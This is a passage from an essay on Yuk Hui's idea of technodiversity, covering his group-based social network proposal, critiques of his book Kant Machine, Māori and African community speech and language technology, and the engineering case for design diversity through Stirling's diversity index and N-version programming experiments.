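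In their design, the central record is the project. It has a goal, conditions for meeting it, tasks and members, and the group can update all of these. Projects can merge or split into smaller ones. One of their models is the website Ushahidi, which local people and volunteers abroad used after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti to collect text messages and map the crisis.

A flood in a small town shows what would change for users. On a profile-based network, a resident posts a photograph of a blocked bridge to her profile. Her friends can like it or comment on it, but an ambulance driver who doesn't know her may never see it. On the network that Hui and Halpin propose, she would join the flood project and record the blocked bridge with a place, a time and a tag. Another member could take on the task of checking it, and the driver would find it on the shared map. After the flood, the group could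 split into one project to repair houses and another to plan better warnings.

Members would also have discussion boards and wikis, and could stay anonymous if the group agreed. The system would store their data in RDF, an open format that records facts as short statements that other programs can read, so a group could take its work elsewhere. Someone who leaves Facebook, by contrast, loses contacts and profile data. But users would have to belong to a project to get full use of the site, so it would not work well for someone who just wants to show old friends photos of a new baby.

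The owner of a social network's servers would lose the most. Facebook uses its graph of personal connections to predict which products each person might want. Hui and Halpin want each group of users to encrypt its data with shared keys, so that neither the administrators nor the internet provider can read it. The owner could then no longer see who likes what, and would have little to sell to advertisers. The group's members would still measure their project's progress.

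The encryption is harder than the short proposal suggests. It keeps administrators out only if the members' own devices encrypt the data before sending it. The server could not then read the data to search or map it, so those devices would have to do that work too. The group would need new keys whenever a member left on bad terms. Unless the designers took further measures, the owner could still record when each account connects and how much it sends.

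Somebody also has to pay for the servers. The CCCB Lab version calls for an economy based on more than marketing, click rates and user numbers, but does not describe one. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research Global funded work on a prototype, according to IRI, the Paris research institute where Hui was a postdoctoral researcher. A grant like this can pay an engineer to build something, but not for running it indefinitely.

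The network's elements, in Simondon's sense of the term, are familiar, since office software already has task lists, wikis and shared files. The design differs in how it combines them and in who controls the network. A second Facebook under another owner would only add a supplier, whereas this network would have a different purpose. A group might finish its project, be delighted with the result and never log in again, which an advertising company would count as a loss.

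The design does not depend on any particular cosmology either. Its theory of groups comes from France, and its examples come from Haiti and Japan, among other places. Hui's best practical case therefore supports having technologies with different purposes, but not the harder claim that each culture's picture of the world leads to its own machines.

### Epistemological diplomacy and the charge of abstractness

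Communities that each build their own technology could end up isolated or hostile. Hui's answer is epistemological diplomacy, the subject of the last chapter of *Machine and Sovereignty*. Ordinary diplomats mostly bargain for their states over trade and weapons. Epistemological diplomacy would focus on ways of knowing and create joint programmes that help the diversity of species, thought and technology to develop. It would also connect localities without going through their governments.

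Universities would probably do much of this work, since they already exchange people and ideas across borders and can spend years on a question without having to develop a product. Hui's own research is an example of such work. He edited a book about cybernetics, the science of systems that correct themselves through feedback, in the United States, the Soviet Union, Poland, France, China, Japan and Latin America. He told Perera and Koh that the book also covers the failure of regions outside the United States to make cybernetics their own. He also cites the historian Slava Gerovitch on the differences between American and Soviet artificial intelligence. Such histories show that a field which now looks uniform once had several branches, although learning about those branches does not revive them.

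But universities are not very independent. They depend on states and companies for money, and they compete in the same rankings and journals, which is itself a kind of monotechnology. Governments can also refuse visas or ban chip exports. The review *Yuk Hui, ‘Machine and Sovereignty’*, in Theory, Culture & Society, finds that problems of sovereignty persist in Hui's approach, and asks how planetary thinking is possible while nation-states have an "iron-grip" on politics. The parties also have no agreed standard for judging one another's ways of life. Hui acknowledges that a state could excuse the abuse of women as part of its culture, and calls the problem of relativism unresolved.

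Critics complain that the programme is abstract, and they have a point. Hui explains at length what he rejects, such as an enlarged state, a worldwide vote by telephone or a return to tradition. He says much less about who would build the alternatives, who would pay for them and how anyone would know whether they worked. Epistemological diplomacy is the vaguest part, because he describes no institution or procedure for it.

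One reply is that a detailed blueprint would contradict the programme, because a philosopher who specified the right technology for everybody would be proposing another monotechnology. Hui says that technodiversity is "not yet a solution", and adds that there is no solution as such. The reply is a good reason to leave designs to the people who will use them, but a weaker one for omitting how they might choose a design, finance it and protect it from larger competitors, because those problems are much the same everywhere.

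The social network is a better reply, since it shows that Hui's ideas can lead to a specification that engineers could build and criticise. The programme is weaker on adoption. In the early 2010s the activist networks Lorea and Crabgrass, which favoured groups and shared workspaces, had around 50,000 users each, while Facebook had about a billion. More than a decade after the proposal, Hui was still complaining to Perera and Koh that everyone continues to use Facebook or Twitter. A good alternative evidently isn't enough when people's friends all use another network, and Hui has no plan for solving this problem.

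In a more recent case, an organisation in Brazil approached Hui in the summer of 2023 about a project on technodiversity. Elon Musk's satellite service Starlink had reached the Amazon rainforest, so Indigenous people could go online by phone and order products from Amazon.com. Hui asks whether they have to go through the same modernisation as everyone else, or could have other social networks and other kinds of community organisation. The question was timely because habits had not yet settled, but the answers will have to come from working community projects.

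### "Kant Machine"

Hui's latest book, *Kant Machine* (2026), takes a different direction. It applies Kant's questions about human beings to machines, asking whether they can know, judge, act morally and help to make peace.

Hui denies that larger datasets automatically produce knowledge. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026) summarises an interview about the book in which he refers to Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, who can forget nothing and therefore loses the ability to generalise. The story fits a database better than a trained AI model. A model cannot store all of its training data, and it often solves problems that were not in that data. Hui's point is stronger if it concerns which questions people ask of the data, since no amount of data settles that.

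Hui gives machines more credit than many critics do. A clock stops when one gear is missing, whereas a spider that loses two legs regains its balance and walks on. Hui argues that cybernetics blurred this difference between machines and organisms, because machines that adjust themselves through feedback behave more and more like organisms. He had already told Perera and Koh that critics who call ChatGPT mechanical and human thought organic are mistaken. In the book, he calls recursivity, a process's repeated return to its own results, the "soul" of generative AI. He connects it with Kant's reflective judgement, which starts from a particular case and looks for a rule, whereas determinative judgement applies a rule one already has.

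Hui is stricter about morality. For Kant, autonomous beings give themselves laws through reason, and Hui holds that a machine always follows rules that someone else has imposed. He therefore thinks that debates about alignment, the effort to make AI follow human norms, focus on the wrong question. Norms differ between cultures and within a single country, and in his view people cannot outsource judgement to weapons that select targets or to chatbots that tell them what they want to hear. He describes peace as a process that people have to keep repeating and revising, and he does not expect a superintelligence to calculate it from above.

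Hui spoke at a symposium in Berlin on 30 June 2026. The organisers remarked in the programme, ICI Berlin's *Intelligence and Technodiversity* (2026), that Hui's book mentions neither cosmotechnics nor technodiversity, and concluded that it leaves the relationship between intelligence and different cosmologies open to interpretation. The omission is odd, because the book's argument about alignment could easily lead to technodiversity. If people's norms conflict, a single model with a single set of norms will suit some of them at the expense of others. But the same premise could also lead to one common system whose norms everybody negotiates, and the book does not make clear which Hui would prefer.

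In *The Thinking Machine*, Alex Taek-Gwang Lee (2026) objects mainly that Hui applies the term "recursivity" to processes that only resemble one another. In mathematics, a function can refer to itself. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, while the finished model generates each new piece of text from the preceding ones, usually without changing the parameters. Each process returns to an earlier state for a different purpose, and none of them involves judging whether its goal is good.

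Lee supports this with a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts reduced a nerve cell to a device that either fires or does not. They showed that a network of such devices could carry out logical operations and, if it had loops, could behave as if it remembered. The loop reproduces the behaviour without explaining how a living being remembers. The example also complicates Hui's history of AI, which contrasts rule-following machines with machines that learn by association. Lee points out that this early neural network was thoroughly logical, and that today's networks combine a fixed architecture with statistical learning.

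Hui is right to distinguish training from use, and the difference matters for adoption. Someone who corrects a chatbot changes what it writes next in that conversation, but not the model. The user therefore adapts to the model, and the company decides whether to use the correction in later training.

Lee and Hui are closer on moral autonomy than the criticism suggests. Lee cites Kant's example of a wound-up turnspit, a device for roasting meat, which seems to move by itself but only carries out what somebody put into it. He concludes that greater complexity never turns such a mechanism into a free agent, and Hui also denies machines moral autonomy. A weakness of this shared position is that if machines lack autonomy by definition, nothing they do could count as evidence either way. People also get their first goals from outside, from their genes and upbringing, so Lee and Hui need to explain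 what people can do with those goals that no machine could.

Lee's criticism is most useful on politics. He says the central issue in alignment is the power of people and institutions to set a machine's objectives, so it is necessary to examine how they negotiate norms and who is accountable for the result. He warns that appeals to national or cultural values treat divided communities as homogeneous. Hui's supporters should take this warning seriously, because if a ministry commissions an AI with its nation's values, most of the nation may still have to adapt to that AI.

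### A diversity of artificial intelligences

Hui has connected AI with technodiversity more directly in interviews. In *I don't think we can get a fairer world by collecting more data*, a March 2024 interview with the Basque magazine Argia, he said there is no diversity of artificial intelligences and asked how people might promote one. He recalled that researchers first tried to represent the world in symbols and reason from them logically, until neural networks that learn from data took over. He thinks this shift changed the idea of intelligence but left it narrow, because developers now picture a world made of facts and treat intelligence as the ability to analyse them. He wants the idea to also cover the intelligence people use in everyday dealings with their communities.

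Hui's example is facial recognition that fails to identify black people. Developers propose to collect more photographs of black faces, but Hui doubts that this will produce a fairer world. More photographs would probably reduce the errors, but a police force could then use the improved system to watch the same people more closely. Hui objects to treating accuracy as the system's standard of success.

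Hui does not describe an AI built on another idea of intelligence, but Simondon's levels suggest where to look for one. At the level of elements, researchers could try a different learning method or kind of chip. They could also build a different technical individual, such as a model that organises a village's disagreements and leaves the decision to the villagers. A different ensemble would change who labels the data, who sets the objectives and who may retrain the model.

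Open-weight models make some of this possible now, but a community that trained one further for its own purposes would face much the same difficulty as the builders of an independent Android. As Lee notes, developers fix a model's architecture, its way of dividing text into units and its measure of error before training begins, and these choices determine what the model can treat as data. A community that starts from the finished weights inherits all of these choices, and it gets a new version only if the developer decides to publish one.

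## Community, Indigenous and pluriversal technology

People who build technology for a particular community usually start with a practical problem rather than a theory. Their language may be losing speakers, or they may have boxes of cassettes that nobody has time to transcribe. Their case for technodiversity depends less on cosmotechnics than on who decides what a tool is for. Several older critics of industrial society help explain why that matters.

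### Weeds, cars and sugar cane

Hui takes the phrase "monoculture of the mind" from Vandana Shiva, who argues in her 1993 book *Monocultures of the Mind* that a dominant system of knowledge makes others disappear from view. She writes that experts trained in that system at first fail to notice local knowledge. If they do notice it, they call it primitive or unscientific, and they treat their own knowledge as universal although it also came from a particular place. They then change the land to suit what they know, which leaves the local knowledge with nothing to apply to.

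One of Shiva's examples is bathua, a leafy vegetable rich in vitamin A that grows among the wheat in Indian fields. Villagers eat it, but agronomists who judge a field by its grain classify it as a weed, and farmers who take their advice kill it with herbicide. The wheat harvest goes up, and the loss of bathua goes unrecorded because nobody was measuring it. Shiva is less convincing when she implies that the older farms were better overall, since the extra wheat also fed people. Comparing the gain in wheat with the loss of greens would require measuring both.

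Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, makes a similar argument about AI, using the political scientist James Scott's history of German forestry. Eighteenth-century foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Production and tax revenue rose, and the method became the world standard. But the soil deteriorated without leaf litter, storms and disease did more damage, and foresters eventually had to add fertiliser and bring back birds. The harm took several generations to become visible. Schmer-Galunder fears something similar from AI systems that learn mostly from English text. The forestry example is a good warning about measuring only one thing, but it is not evidence of how alike today's AI systems are.

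Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, proposed a test for individual tools in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). A tool is convivial if anyone can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. One person's use must not get in the way of another's, nobody should need a certificate to use the tool, and its existence must not oblige anyone to use it. The telephone passes because callers can say whatever they like to whomever they like. Cars fail once shops and jobs have moved so far apart that people can no longer walk to them. Illich calls this a radical monopoly. More car manufacturers would not end it, which is why a diversity of suppliers can still leave people with no real choice.

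The Colombian anthropologist Arturo Escobar applies this kind of criticism to the whole idea of progress. He wants a "pluriverse", a world with room for many worlds, in which no people's way of living is the standard for judging the others. In February 2026, according to *Pluralising Technology* (González Senosiain, 2026), he told an audience in Cali that AI was now "the principal anti-relational force", meaning that it separates people from one another and from the places they live in. In a lecture in Cuenca, Ecuador, in October, he recalled the world exhibitions that ranked peoples by their machines, from the Crystal Palace in 1851 to the human zoos of St Louis in 1904. González Senosiain sees the same ranking in today's talk of an AI race and of countries falling behind.

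Escobar's most concrete example is the valley of the River Cauca in Colombia, which the sugar industry has transformed over the past century. He says that progress and "terricide" coincide there. The Mapuche thinker Moira Millán and a movement of Indigenous women developed the term for the killing of ecosystems, peoples and the spiritual life that joins them. A person who used to fish in the river may not see the progress that someone counting tonnes of sugar will see. González Senosiain applies this to AI, asking who measures its progress and who is harmed by it.

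The question is good, but Escobar makes it harder to answer by treating AI as a single thing. If AI is one technology with one worldview built into it, communities can only accept or refuse it. He called his analysis "a provisional, contestable hypothesis", and the best way to contest it is to look at what communities have built.

### How a Māori radio station built a speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitāia that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. They set it up in 1990 to keep their language on the air after decades of government suppression. Its own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), records that 84% of the tribes' members live outside the region. At a meeting in 2013, elders agreed that the station's recordings should go online. The station did not want to give a company like Google rights over the recordings, so it built its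 own platform, which around 20 Māori radio stations now use.

By 2017 the station had thousands of hours of digitised recordings, and transcribing them by hand was very slow. In 2018 it won a grant to teach computers Māori. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* names a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, as the station's technical partner.

A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with the exact words spoken. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how the station collected them. Staff first explained the project to elders and asked them to come in and read phrases aloud. The elders' voices mattered most because the archive held their speech, but the model also needed recordings of children, middle-aged people and learners. The station then ran a public campaign, and in ten days more than 2,500 people signed up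 and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of recordings. Mahelona and Jones (2020), in *Indigenous ASR*, call the shortage of such recordings a primary obstacle for Indigenous communities that want to use speech recognition.

The first recogniser used DeepSpeech, free software from Mozilla. Engineers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. A talk listed by the University of Cambridge gave 14% for the early model. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours and the station switched to the chipmaker Nvidia's version of a newer design called Conformer. The early figures of 14% and 27% may differ because the station used different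 test sentences. Nvidia's page gives an accuracy of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

Leoni and colleagues also describe a model that the station refused to release. The existing model tended to lose the text when a second person started speaking. The engineers trained a new model on joined recordings of different speakers, and its error rate was lower. But the language specialists who read the transcripts found a new fault. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier models spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote *whakamua*, "forward", as "haka mua", which is gibberish.

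The team suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of added English recordings, in which the letter h is often pronounced "h". They delayed the model's release and added about 90 hours with a lot of regional speech, along with more than 500 hours of artificial data that switches between Māori and English. They had also noticed that the model confused *ko* and *kua*, two small words that mark tense, but decided this fault alone need not delay the release because the sentence was grammatical with either word.

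A company serving the whole country might reasonably have released the model, since it made fewer mistakes overall. But Te Hiku answers to five tribes, and the model garbled their accent. The station added diversity of purpose because it judged success by a different standard, which changed what the engineers built. It also added another supplier and some diversity of design, since its training data came from its own community, although it borrowed the underlying technique.

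### A licence based on guardianship

Te Hiku says it looks after the recordings rather than owning them, a relationship Māori call *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It lets outsiders use its language tools online under a *kaitiakitanga* licence. According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), the licence forbids surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data, using the tools to build collections of Māori text or speech, and anything else that conflicts with Māori control of Māori data. Users must sign a binding agreement before getting access. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who submit recordings for transcription remain the guardians of those recordings.

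Illich might have objected to Te Hiku's licence, because users need permission and can't use the data for any purpose they choose. The licence gives a serious reason for these restrictions. Most Indigenous people lack the computers and engineers to take advantage of free tools and data, so opening everything would mainly help those who already have both. Whether this justifies the restrictions depends on who would otherwise use the data. Open access would benefit both a Māori schoolteacher and a company selling surveillance software, but the licence lets Te Hiku treat them differently.

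The protection is limited, however. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective rights to privacy. Te Hiku could take a customer to court for breaking their agreement, but the agreement does not bind a company that has not signed it and collects Māori speech elsewhere.

Another Māori company, Āhau, relies on engineering instead. It makes an app for genealogies, which many Māori regard as sacred. The app encrypts a family's records on the family's own devices or on a computer that belongs to the kinship group, and Āhau keeps no copy. Commercial genealogy sites, by contrast, profit from the data they hold. The belief that genealogies are sacred has affected how the software is structured, which is the kind of example Hui's argument lacked. It is a modest example, because plenty of people without that belief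 also build encrypted software with no central server.

### Comparison with general models

General speech models now cover Māori too. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on public recordings, including translated Wikipedia sentences that native speakers read aloud. On Māori, the largest version of Meta's Omnilingual model got 7.8% of characters wrong, compared with 9.0% for an older Meta model and 17.2% for OpenAI's Whisper.

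These numbers are character error rates, so they can't be compared directly with Te Hiku's 10%, which is a word error rate. A single wrong letter makes a whole word wrong, so a model's word error rate is normally higher than its character error rate. Te Hiku's model may therefore get fewer letters wrong than Omnilingual, although Te Hiku also chose its own test sentences. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* also uses word error rate, and puts the company's commercial model between 10% and 25% on Māori. A fair test would run all the models on the same recordings, including some of elders who say "hakarongo". On the published figures, Te Hiku's model is probably level with the best general models or ahead of them, though probably not by much.

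General models can also fail when people mix languages. Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, used Whisper on interviews with older Chinese New Zealanders. Their test recording was mostly in English, with some Cantonese, Taishanese and Māori. When the researchers let Whisper detect the main language, six of the eight versions identified it as Māori. In another passage, Whisper transcribed a speaker's Taishanese for "thank you" as "or Dear".

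Even so, Whisper was useful to them. They estimated that transcribing all 12 hours and 42 minutes by hand would have taken about 508 hours, while Whisper produced a first draft in five. Volunteers still had to correct the draft, especially the non-English parts. The project has its own purpose, preserving a community's language and memories, but it did not add to the diversity of technical designs.

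### African languages and a dictionary without a centre

Masakhane, a network of African researchers and volunteers, began in 2019 with a wider aim than Te Hiku's. Its members wanted Africans to build language technology for Africa's roughly two thousand languages. In a 2020 paper, Wilhelmina Nekoto and dozens of co-authors describe how translators, text collectors, programmers and evaluators worked together on machine translation, many without formal training in the field. They produced benchmarks for more than thirty languages, and speakers checked the translations for about a third of these.

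Masakhane's participatory method brought many new people into researching and building translation systems, and gave speakers a say in what counts as a good translation. It added much less diversity of design, because the technique was fairly standard and participants could run a shared program on Google's free computers. It also did not control one of its main sources of data, the publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses, which supplied much of the training text because they existed in so many languages.

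Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, cite this work when they warn that projects become extractive if communities only supply data and have no part in the design or the benefits. The supply of data has grown, and Singh and colleagues list several recent collections of African speech, including NaijaVoices and African Next Voices. They also trained a separate version of Whisper for each of 102 languages, using at most about 100 hours of speech per language. Their results show that progress was uneven in September 2026.

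On Hausa, Whisper got 33.7% of characters wrong, while the specialised version got 5.5% wrong, fewer than any general model tested. On Shona, the specialised version got 8.4% wrong and Omnilingual 3.7%. On Luo, specialised training raised Whisper's error rate from 34% to 77%, while Omnilingual's was 7.3%. On Igbo, even the best system got about one character in seven wrong. General models have overtaken small specialised ones in some African languages but not in others, and some languages still lack a very accurate speech recogniser.

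LiveLanguage, a European initiative with partners around the world, changes the design more deeply. Koch, Bella and colleagues explain in *Layers of technology in pluriversal design* (2024) that many multilingual dictionaries for computers grew out of an English one. Researchers arranged the meanings of English words in a tree and attached other languages to it, so a word with no English equivalent fitted badly or not at all. LiveLanguage instead uses a database of concepts, with each language's words linked directly to them. If a language has separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, each word can be linked to its own concept. For English, both concepts can be left blank and "uncle" linked to a broader one.

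This is roughly the flexible common standard that would have solved the kinship problem in Hui's anecdote about the World Wide Web Consortium. It also shows that a shared system can support variety if its designers allow for it. But somebody still has to decide when words in two languages mean the same thing, and a team of computer scientists may get this wrong. Koch and Giunchiglia's description of the layer of concepts as "language-neutral" is therefore a slight overstatement.

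Koch and colleagues divide language technology into five layers: the software, the languages it represents, the norms it represents, the money behind it and the settings in which people use it. They describe their work on these layers as incomplete and uneven, and acknowledge that they did not design it with the communities concerned. LiveLanguage has therefore diversified design but has not yet given small language groups much power over the purpose. In their 2026 paper, Koch and Giunchiglia still call the wider effort to take account of culture exploratory, and add that tracking cultural change would bring costs that never end.

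### Borrowed chips and borrowed models

Critics can fairly say that the community projects depend on the companies they offer an alternative to. Te Hiku trained its models on eight Nvidia chips and uses Nvidia's free software, and government grants paid for much of the work. The Chinese New Zealanders ran OpenAI's model on Google's computers. In *How to Survive Artificial Intelligence*, even the sympathetic Griziotti (2026) calls experiments such as shared local networks and decolonial datasets "fragile, partial, interstitial".

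Donated computing is especially precarious because the donation can end. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, worked on an AI-generated voice that the university's *A voice for the future* describes as the first in the Māori of the Waikato and Maniapoto tribes. A Wellington company gave him hosting and computing power for one year, according to Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026). Somebody will have to pay for both when that year ends.

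Small projects may also become unnecessary. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents an open speech recognition model for more than 1,600 languages, far more than separate community teams could cover soon. A tribe could download it and skip years of work. If the only goal is an accurate transcript, this is often the sensible choice, and building everything from scratch may waste scarce money and skilled people's time.

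But transcripts were never Te Hiku's only goal. The station could hold back a faulty model because it had the authority to do so and people who recognised the fault. Users of a general model can report such a fault and hope for a better version. The station also kept its recordings and specialists when it replaced Mozilla's software with Nvidia's, and it can switch again if something better comes along. Depending on a supplier is less dangerous when a community holds what nobody could replace, such as recordings of elders who have since died.

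Singh and colleagues found that modest amounts of local speech often improve a general model a great deal, which suggests a compromise. A community could train an open-weight model further on its own recordings and keep control of both the recordings and the new version. It would gain diversity of purpose cheaply, but the new version would inherit many of the base model's weaknesses, and the community would still need chips to run it.

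Control of data gives a community less power over what other people do. Te Hiku's licence can stop a customer from using its tools to monitor Māori speakers, but it cannot stop anyone from doing this with Omnilingual. As general models improve, companies also have less reason to come to Te Hiku and accept its conditions. *Digital Colonisation 2.0* (Husband, June 2026) reported Māori experts' warnings that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections. The experts are right that licences alone will not be enough, because only a law could bind companies that have not signed one.

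### Who decides what to share?

Māori disagree about how to protect their data and whom to work with, although the term "community control" can suggest that a community has one opinion. Karaitiana Taiuru, who writes about Māori data, argues that discussions of data sovereignty have typically relied on Eurocentric views of Māori society and ignored traditional Māori models of property. He proposes five new licences, based on Te Hiku's original one. His objection is partly about which Māori institutions should hold the rights, and a single licence can't settle that question for everybody.

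Keegan has not released the model publicly. He is discussing its future with the people closest to the voice, three tribes who he thinks should be the model's guardians instead of his university. This respects the tribes' authority but takes time, and they may not agree with one another.

Others prefer to work with the large companies. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the official Māori language commission, had worked with Google to improve how its maps pronounce Māori place names. Far more people will hear Google's directions than will ever use Te Hiku's tools, so the commission's choice makes sense if the aim is for everyone to hear the names said properly. Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, is warier of such products. In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names*, he called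 50% accuracy unacceptable as a benchmark, said that harming a language can be worse than doing nothing, and called for investment in Māori-led organisations. The two approaches are compatible in principle, since Google could pay such organisations and accept their standards, but Google would still decide what its maps say.

*Who Owns the Future?* (Tukaki, 2026) reported in October that the Māori technology leader Dan Te Whenua Walker wants Indigenous communities to help shape AI instead of just consuming it. That aim does not settle whether they should do so inside or outside the large companies.

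Withholding data can also hurt the community itself. According to Te Hiku's history, people who fear exploitation sometimes withhold knowledge even from their own relatives, which stops them from passing it on. Recordings can't help people learn a language if nobody hears them. Te Hiku tries to avoid this problem by letting people listen on its own platform while restricting what companies can do with the data. This distinction seems right, although anyone who can listen to a recording can probably copy it.

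Individuals also differ. Of the five people Wong and colleagues interviewed, one wanted the recordings released only after death, while another wanted them freely available without the need for permission. An archive can respect both wishes because it stores each recording separately. A model trained on all five voices could not do so as easily, because its parameters would mix what it learned from each speaker, and removing one person's contribution might require retraining.

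## The engineering and economic case for keeping several designs

Te Hiku Media built its own speech recogniser because it had its own purpose. Some engineers and economists want several designs even when everyone has the same purpose, because any one design may break or turn out to be a poor choice. To make this case, they need a way to compare how diverse two sets of technologies are, and counting the technologies is not enough.

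### Measuring diversity

Stirling (2007) splits diversity into three properties in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*. Variety is the number of types, balance is how evenly the types share the total, and disparity is how much they differ from one another. Twenty kinds of beetle have plenty of variety but little disparity, so they are less diverse than a smaller number of species that includes insects, reptiles and mammals. A country's electricity supply is not very diverse if it draws on three very different energy sources but gets 90% of its power from one of them.

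Stirling combines the three properties in one formula. For every pair of types, he multiplies the disparity between them by both their shares, and then he adds up the results:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the disparity between types i and j, pᵢ and pⱼ are their shares of the total, and each pair counts once. Suppose five nearly identical systems each have a fifth of the market, and the disparity between any two of them is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the ten pairs contributes 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.004, so D is 0.04. Now suppose two very different systems, with a disparity of 0.9, each have half the market. Their single pair gives a D of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.225. By this measure, the market with two systems is more than five times as diverse as the market with five. Even if one of the two systems had 90% of the market, D would be 0.081, still about twice as high as for the five.

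The index US regulators use to assess market shares measures variety and balance but not disparity, so the five systems would count as the more diverse market. That makes sense for regulating prices, but not for assessing the risk that every system will crash on the same day.

The general formula raises the disparity to the power α and the product of the shares to the power β. Both exponents equal 1 in the examples above. Setting α to 0 removes disparity from the calculation, and setting β to 0 removes the shares. If both are 0, the formula only counts pairs, and the set of five systems scores ten times as high as the other set. Stirling recommends trying different values to see whether a conclusion depends on them. He calls the formula a heuristic because he doubts that any single index could measure diversity definitively.

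Disparity is the hardest number to choose, because it depends on what one compares. Ten chatbots built on one base model may be quite different in their ownership but nearly the same in their security weaknesses. It therefore makes sense to calculate D separately for suppliers, designs and purposes. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, objects that Stirling's formula does not separate variety from balance, and proposes measuring variety, balance and disparity each on its own scale from 0 to 1. This would help someone who wants to raise a low score, since a market with too few designs needs new ones, while a market where one design has nearly all the users may only need easier switching.

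### When backups fail together

Engineers care about disparity mainly because of correlated failure, where several systems fail in the same cases more often than they would by chance. Suppose a hospital has three systems that can each do the same job, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if three tenths of each system's failures come from a shared cause, such as a faulty component from the same factory, that cause disables all three 3% of the time. Coincidences among their other failures add only about 0.04%, so the hospital loses all three systems about thirty times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

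Buying more systems of the same kind hardly helps. Ten independent systems would all fail together once in ten billion tries, but ten systems with the shared cause would still fail together 3% of the time. Getting below 3% requires removing the shared cause or adding a system that does not have it.

Correlation does less damage when the hospital goes by what at least two of the three systems report. Independent systems then give it a wrong majority at most 2.8% of the time. Systems with the shared cause do so about 4.4% of the time, which is still less than half the failure rate of a single system. Correlated failures therefore weaken the case for having backups but don't eliminate it.

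### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers once hoped to make software failures independent through N-version programming, in which N teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The programs then run at once on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the probability of a wrong result falls roughly with the N'th power of each program's failure rate.

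Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to decide from a set of radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each student got the same specification and 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further random cases and compared the output with that of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

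Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same case if they failed independently. The expected number was about 127 in a million, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and the actual number was 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

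About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one student checked whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in theory but not with a computer's rounded numbers. The shared mistakes turned up at both universities, and even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

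Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that this is enough to produce correlated failures even in programs written by people who never meet. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and every program has an even chance of failing on a hard case but never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails 5% of the time. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.25% of the time. Instead they do so 2.5% of the time, because all the failures come from the hard cases.

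Knight and Leveson drew only limited conclusions from their one experiment, which used short programs of at most 1,004 lines. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works, and they advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. Supporters of the method still criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers complained that some of these critics had described it inaccurately.

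Two programs can also be useful without a majority vote. The Airbus A310 airliner had two programs for controlling its slats and flaps, movable parts of the wing. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if their two programs disagreed. Both arrangements need a safe way to stop, and neither protects against both programs making the same mistake.

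Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 23 AI models from several companies. They gave each model the original specification and asked for one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. In a million further test cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle.

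Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios never failed, though the worst trios failed 419 times. Some of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which was responsible for more than half of all the individual failures. When two programs in a trio had made the same mistake about the circle, they outvoted the third even if it was right.

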